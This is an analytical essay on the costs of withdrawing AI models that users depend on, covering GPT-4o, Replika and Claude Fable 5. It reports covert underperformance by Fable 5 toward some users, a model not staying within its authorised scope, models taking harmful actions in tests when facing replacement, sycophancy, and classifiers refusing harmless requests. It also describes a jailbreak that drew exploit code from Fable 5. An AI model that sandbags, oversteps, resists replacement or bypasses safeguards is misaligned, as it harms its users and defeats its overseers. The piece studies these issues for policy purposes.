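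EmpathyC, an automated system that uses a language model as a judge, scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking all the earlier messages into account. "Empathy" meant recognising, validating and reflecting the user's emotional state. "Crisis detection" meant noticing signs of danger and responding properly, and "advice safety" meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical questions to professionals.

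| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Boundaries between user and AI | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, except in the mental health scenarios. There the newer models scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, and the difference was probably real. The clearest changes were in safety, where crisis detection improved and advice safety got worse. The weighted total doesn't settle which model was safer overall, because the total depends on the weight given to each quality. Keeman and Keeman gave crisis detection 30% of the total and advice safety 20%. If those two weights were swapped, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini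 would tie at 9.20.

Some serious failures don't show up in the averages. In a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, and it failed to recognise the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini did worse with a user who had panic attacks, scoring 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

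The paper discloses that its first author founded the company that makes EmpathyC and that nobody had yet checked the system's scores against those of human experts. The judge could also share the newer models' habits of expression or reward replies for sounding careful.

### How users could be right that something changed

Keeman and Keeman conclude that campaigners were wrong about what they had lost. The study's results count against the claim that later models became worse at acknowledging feelings. But they don't show that talking to those models felt the same as talking to GPT-4o, because the test left out much of what might have made it feel different.

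All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, so the scale left little room for a difference to appear. The researchers also told every model to be warm, and a newer model that is cooler by default may become warm when told to. In a made-up example, a user writes that their dog Biscuit has died. One model replies, "Oh no, not Biscuit. What was he like?" Another says that it is sorry for their loss and that grief for a pet is real and valid. A judge could reasonably give each reply a 9, since both recognise the feeling and respond kindly, but the user may find that only the first sounds like a friend.

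The test also used somewhat different models from the ones campaigners were comparing. It used GPT-5-mini, while OpenAI had offered campaigners GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as replacements for GPT-4o. The researchers tested GPT-4o through the API, so unless they used the alias for the ChatGPT version, they tested a 2024 snapshot that lacked the changes OpenAI made in 2025.

The test also didn't include any prior history between user and model. Campaigners were comparing a successor with a model they had spent months learning to talk to, and a scripted conversation of ten messages can't reproduce that familiarity. GPT-5 could have matched GPT-4o in every measurable respect and still felt unfamiliar for a while.

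Keeman and Keeman think users missed GPT-4o because it was less predictable. People tend to judge an experience by its best or worst moments and how it ended, so they may remember a model that is sometimes brilliant as better than one that is always good. GPT-4o's scores for crisis detection did vary about twice as much as GPT-5-mini's. But its empathy scores varied only slightly more, and spotting a crisis is not what most campaigners remember fondly. o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, yet there was no comparable campaign for it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is plausible but means the comparison can't support their theory.

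They also suggest that users took GPT-4o's caution about advice as a sign of care. But in one in five of the posts that made a demand, campaigners objected to changes such as routing, unnecessary warnings and stricter safety behaviour. People who missed that caution would have had less reason to complain about warnings.

Users could also be wrong about what changed. Many first used GPT-5 when its router was broken, and knowing that a reply comes from a model they resent could make it seem colder. A blind trial would help separate these effects. Former GPT-4o users would talk for several weeks to either the old model or a successor, with their own memories and past conversations loaded, without knowing which one they had. If they couldn't tell the two apart, or liked both equally, the successor would be equivalent for them in the way that matters most. Only OpenAI could run this trial properly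 now, because nobody outside the company can use the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o.

### What style settings can replace

The style settings that OpenAI offered people who missed GPT-4o's manner should help users who mainly find newer models curt or formal. But if the settings work by adding instructions to the conversation, they may be too imprecise to control subtle behaviour, as Jang said of system prompts after the April 2025 rollback. Asking for more enthusiasm is easier than specifying when to make a joke or how to pick up a half-finished thought.

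Judging by Wu's figures, users rarely wanted to keep GPT-4o for its style alone. Of the 7,002 posts that gave its style or the quality of its replies as a reason to keep it, only 749 gave no other reason, and those made up about 3% of all posts that gave a reason. The most common additional reason was trust or a relationship, given in 42% of the posts about style. Better settings might ease some of these other complaints, since people may trust a model partly because of how it talks. But they don't fix a broken promise to give notice or stop ChatGPT from routing a conversation to a different model.

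### Whether a persona can move to another model

Some users had given GPT-4o a name and a character and wanted to keep that persona after the model was withdrawn. They can give another model written material, such as old conversations, saved facts about their lives and a description of how the character speaks, and have it play the character. Users with technical skills can also train a model on GPT-4o's old replies, as some did in early 2026, so that it picks up habits of expression that are hard to describe.

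Users can't take the model that produced the replies with them. A new model given the same description will differ in small ways, such as which details it responds to first and when it disagrees, and these differences may be clearest in situations the old conversations never covered. A close imitation is enough for some users, but others think the companion existed only in GPT-4o. One of them wrote, in a post that Lai quotes, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another compared using a new model to meeting a new person.

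Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship" and thinks it explains why so few protesters wrote about moving elsewhere. She recommends that companies plan for the end of a model by offering archives, optional access to the old version, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to the next model. The third would be the most useful to a developer that needs to withdraw a model completely, because it doesn't require keeping the old one in service.

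How long dependence delays a withdrawal will therefore depend partly on what users think they are losing. Someone who has built a working routine around a model can rebuild it, given time and a capable successor. Someone who misses a familiar voice may accept a good imitation. A user who believes that Rui was GPT-4o will probably not accept any successor, and another six months with the model may only strengthen the bond.

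## Whether the lesson holds when a model is withdrawn for safety

OpenAI did not say GPT-4o was dangerous when it removed the model in August 2025, so it could bring the model back without breaking any promise about safety. A developer withdrawing a model under an if-then commitment would already have announced a danger sign, and giving in to users would mean serving a model it had just called dangerous. The August reversal may therefore be weak evidence about whether users could stop such a withdrawal.

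### What a declared danger would change

Even people who sided with the users in August made an exception for danger. Platformer argued that AI companies should give people at least several months to move to another model, "except in case of risk of catastrophic harm". Drivers accept a recall for faulty brakes, but they would resent losing a car because the manufacturer wanted to sell fewer models. OpenAI also had little reason to resist the users' demands in August, since restoring GPT-4o only meant using some computing capacity and having a more cluttered model menu.

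The losses would be much the same, though. Someone whose workflow breaks overnight has to rebuild it whatever the reason, and someone who has lost a companion may not grieve less because the company cites a test result. An emergency withdrawal also leaves no time for the notice that might have softened either loss.

Users may also not believe that safety is the real reason. OpenAI presented safety routing as protection for people in distress. That did not persuade the #keep4o campaigners, but their anger did not stop the company. But routing replaced only some of GPT-4o's replies. Removing the whole model on the same grounds would have been a harder test of whether OpenAI could withstand user opposition.

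Dependence probably matters most when the evidence of danger is weak. Let *p* be the probability that a warning sign is real, *H* the harm the model would do in that case if it stayed in service, and *C*, as before, the cost of removing it. The developer should remove the model once *p* exceeds *C*/*H*. In a made-up example where *H* is $10 billion and removal costs $60 million, that threshold is 0.6%. If dependence raises the cost to $600 million, the threshold rises to 6%. At that higher cost, a company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, with the rest falling on strangers, would wait until the probability reached 60%.

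If-then commitments are meant to prevent this sort of weighing by fixing the response in advance. But someone still has to decide whether the condition has been met, and a company that fears the answer can delay the decision by asking for more tests.

GPT-4o's history is a better guide to withdrawing a model that harms users who are attached to it than to withdrawing one that could help criminals write malware. Most users have no stake in a model's ability to write malware. But when a model feeds delusions or emotional reliance, the people at risk include some of those who most want to keep it, and they may take the warning as an insult.

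### The three withdrawals side by side

| | April 2025 rollback | August 2025 removal | February 2026 retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of what OpenAI removed | 4 days | 15 months | 21 months |
| Notice | None | None | 15 days |
| Who was using it | Everyone on the default | Everyone on the default, plus people who chose it | About 0.1% of users a day, who had to choose it |
| Substitute | The version from a few days earlier | GPT-5, new that day, with a faulty router | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, already in wide use |
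| Reason OpenAI gave | The update had made the model sycophantic | One system would replace a confusing menu | Low use and better successors |
| Outcome | The withdrawal stood | After a day, a promise to restore the model for Plus subscribers | The withdrawal stood, despite an organised protest |

Age alone does not predict whether a withdrawal will last, since OpenAI kept to its decision on both the newest version it removed, in April, and the oldest, in February. (The ages for August and February are counted from GPT-4o's first release, though OpenAI had updated the model several times since.) Lack of notice alone does not predict the outcome either, because OpenAI gave no notice in April or August but backed down only in August. A withdrawal can also last without a safety reason, as OpenAI offered none in February.

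The August withdrawal was the only one of the three to be reversed. It also differed from the other two in its substitute, which was unfamiliar and worked badly on the first day, in how many people lost something they wanted to keep, and in its timing, on the day of a disappointing launch. Each of these differences could explain the reversal equally well, and three cases are too few to tell them apart.

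The most important case for safety would be one in which a developer removes an old, well-loved model without notice because it has declared the model dangerous. None of the three cases fits that description. OpenAI declared a fault in the April update, but users had hardly any attachment to it. In August, many users were attached to the model OpenAI removed, but the company had not declared a fault. The companion app Replika had come closer two years earlier.

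### Replika's change of February 2023

Replika gives each user an AI companion, which many had come to use for erotic role-play. At the start of February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the app, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, users far beyond Italy found that their companions refused sexual conversation. In late March, Luka restored the earlier version, but only for people who had joined before 1 February.

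The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the regulator prompted the change. Its order concerned Italian users and did not require Luka to change the app for everyone else.

Lai cites one paper that describes many users as "distraught" and a case study in which users experienced the sudden change as the death of their companion. In the case study, their grief and sense of betrayal turned into an argument over whether the company or the user should control the relationship. Lai's summary does not give the share of Replika's users who felt like this. Luka had removed one kind of conversation and left the companion in place, but some users still felt they had lost it.

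Luka had a regulator's warning about harm, which OpenAI did not have in August 2025, yet it still reversed the change for the users most attached to the old version. This counts against the idea that a safety concern is enough to keep a withdrawal in place. However, Luka sold little besides companionship, so it depended on attached users, whereas OpenAI could lose the users attached to GPT-4o with little effect on its business. Part of the Italian authority's concern was also about children, and Luka could restore the feature for long-standing customers without dismissing that concern.

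### Claude Fable 5 and the order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that by 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order, requests to them returned errors directing developers to an older model, Opus 4.8.

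The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the tasks on other models and said that many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, and the government published no tests of its own.

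Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. Fable 5 had launched only three days earlier, so that number presumably refers to people who could have used it, and only a fraction of them can have come to rely on it.

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Plaintiffs who want a court to suspend an order quickly usually have to show irreparable harm, so Legion had a reason to use strong language. Three days of access is hardly long enough to build routines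 around a model's behaviour, but Legion argued that, in such a competitive field, it could never regain the ground it lost while it couldn't use the best model. That form of instrumental dependence can begin on launch day, although Legion's competitors had lost Fable 5 too.

Other customers wanted refunds. Many had bought or upgraded a subscription to try Fable 5, and Anthropic offered partial refunds to those who did so between 9 and 14 June. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report based partly on Reddit posts, found that some Americans were still waiting for payment, while EU customers did better because EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days. The reports describe frustration and inconvenience, but none of the mourning that followed GPT-4o's removal.

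The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless coding work. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.

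Some users complained that the model was worse than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions blocked answers to basic biology questions as well as the tighter limits on coding. Others objected to the price. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to pay for each use. Mehta (2026) reported that deadline as final in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, but Anthropic extended it to 12 July and then to 19 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* (2026) attributed the second extension to competition from OpenAI, which was including its new GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary subscriptions.

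The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a developer can remove a widely available model within hours and keep its business running. Anthropic was obeying an order it disagreed with, however, so the case doesn't show whether a developer would do this on its own judgement. After three days, few people can have been as attached to Fable 5 as Replika's users were to their companions.

### Stopping a model before release

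OpenAI made an easier safety decision in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from the launch, but no outside business relied on the model, no members of the public had become attached to it, and customers kept the models they already had.

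GPT-5.6 shows how quickly users can come to object to losing a model. OpenAI unveiled it in late June 2026 but at first restricted it to selected partners, under pressure from the US government. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*, OpenAI complained that the hold kept its best tools from developers and companies. The public launch followed in July. Less than six months later, in late November, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 23 December, and this time users complained. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes one user who said they would cancel their Pro subscription and another who called GPT-5.6 the only model usable for cybersecurity research. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* quotes someone who felt they were losing a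 friend.

Developers can't rely on catching every danger before release. Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside firms spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the government still found reason to suspend it three days later.

### What makes an urgent withdrawal easier

Users still had a working model after both the April rollback and the suspension of Fable 5, but keeping a fallback available takes computing power. OpenAI justified retiring GPT-5.6 by saying it generally retires models two generations back to free computing power. This practice also leaves fewer familiar models in service.

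The fallback model must also be free of the danger that led to the withdrawal. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so if the government was right to worry about that ability, moving everyone to Opus 4.8 did not remove the problem. Similarly, the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was itself somewhat sycophantic.

Customers can prepare their own fallbacks. Law firm Steptoe's *The AI in your practice can vanish by government order*, written after the Fable 5 order, advises businesses not to let anything critical depend on a single model. A business that has already tested its prompts on a second model will suffer less in an emergency, but it pays for that testing even if no emergency comes, and it may have to avoid features that only its preferred model offers.

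Blocking one capability instead of the whole model lets people who don't need that capability keep using the model, but it also blocks some harmless requests. If a classifier wrongly blocked 2% of harmless requests, with the same independent risk for each, someone who sent 50 in a day would have a 64% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless because that made it harder for dangerous ones to get through.

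Users also need to know about the block. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to people it classified as developing advanced language models, without notifying them. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to notify users whenever the limit applied, but it kept the limit. ChatGPT's safety routing had drawn much the same complaint.

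Restricting part of a model's behavior works badly when the dangerous quality is also the one users love. A classifier can usually distinguish a request for an exploit from a request to fix a spreadsheet, but it can't separate what GPT-4o's critics feared from what its defenders valued. Replika's users regarded the blocked conversations as part of the relationship, so a limit that looked narrow to the company removed their reason for using the product.

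A clear public reason would help users distinguish an emergency from a cost cut. Anthropic has proposed a common scale for jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still requires and how easily other people could find the technique. If such a scale had existed in June, the government and Anthropic could at least have argued about the same four scores. But a detailed explanation can help attackers and become evidence in court. The proposed scale also covers only jailbreaks, so it would not measure how dangerous GPT-4o was to a lonely user.

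Brief paid access to the old model, with extra safeguards and no new users, would give existing users time to adjust. ASCII.jp reports that Reddit users proposed something similar for GPT-5.6, with limits on use or an extra charge. This may be reasonable for a model that harms a small number of identifiable users, since the developer can monitor those who remain. This kind of access doesn't make sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because an attacker can also pay for it. Temporary access also tends to last. OpenAI kept GPT-4o for six months after restoring it, and Anthropic twice extended subscribers' access to Fable 5 once a rival offered a good alternative.

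Supporting distressed users requires less compromise than any of these options. A developer can prepare in advance an explanation of what has happened, a way to export conversations, and directions to human help. Reaching the people who most need help is harder, because the company would have to search private conversations to find them. Users who already object to an automated system judging their state of mind might see a message of concern as another such judgment.

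The remaining option is to make models that people don't become so attached to. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a cooler manner but began making it warmer within a week. Replacing models often might also stop people from becoming attached to one, but the reaction to GPT-5.6 suggests that some people do so within a few months. A colder or less predictable chatbot would also be worse for people who use one because it is easy to talk to, including many of the autistic users in the campaigners' survey.

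Some attached users move to another company's model. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) describes people teaching one another to recreate their GPT-4o companions on Anthropic's Claude. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* covers a later petition to save Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose supporters included people who had lost GPT-4o. They remained attached after switching to Claude, and Anthropic now had to deal with that attachment.

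### Anthropic's commitments on retiring models

Anthropic had started to plan for such users before they arrived. In commitments published in November 2025, it listed several drawbacks of retiring a model, including the loss to people who value it, lost research, and possible harm to the model itself. It also listed a safety risk, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

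Besides storing its models' weights, Anthropic promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked Anthropic to offer more guidance to users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a trial support page for people changing models.

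Withdrawing a model by mistake does less harm if the developer has kept the weights. A developer that can restore a model within days can justify removing it on weaker evidence, as long as it is willing to admit a false alarm. But users also have a reason to keep protesting, because they know that the company could bring the model back.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its app and, on request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company chose this model partly because many users loved it, and isn't promising to do the same for others. It adds that the company could not keep every model available because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

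Some safety writers worry about this pattern, in which the models that stay in service are the ones people would fight for. Anthropic also chose Opus 3 because it was the company's best-aligned model at release, which makes it fairly safe to keep. But if researchers found a serious danger in it, Anthropic would have to take it away from the people most attached to it, after telling them it had stayed available after retirement.

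For other models, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. On 30 September 2026 it told developers that Sonnet 4.5 would leave its API on 30 November, 61 days later. The page states no exception for safety, unlike OpenAI's policy for its own API, but it concerns planned retirements. The Fable 5 order showed that a notice period gives users little protection when a government wants a model withdrawn the same evening.

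### Whether safety frameworks plan for dependence

The large developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. None of these categories measures how hard it would be to take a model away from its users.

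In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests measure reliance as a possible harm to users. A model could pass them and still be very hard to withdraw, because a programmer or a disabled user can depend on it without any unhealthy attachment. In its commitments on retiring models, Anthropic acknowledges what users lose, but it published those commitments separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers dangerous capabilities.

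A framework that took dependence into account could name a fallback for each model and set a maximum time for switching to it. Developers could also rehearse the switch. If OpenAI moved a small random group of willing users to the fallback for a week, it would learn how many cancelled, asked for help or stopped using ChatGPT for their usual tasks. The rehearsal would annoy some of them, and a week is too short to reveal much about grief, but OpenAI would have an estimate of *C* before an emergency.
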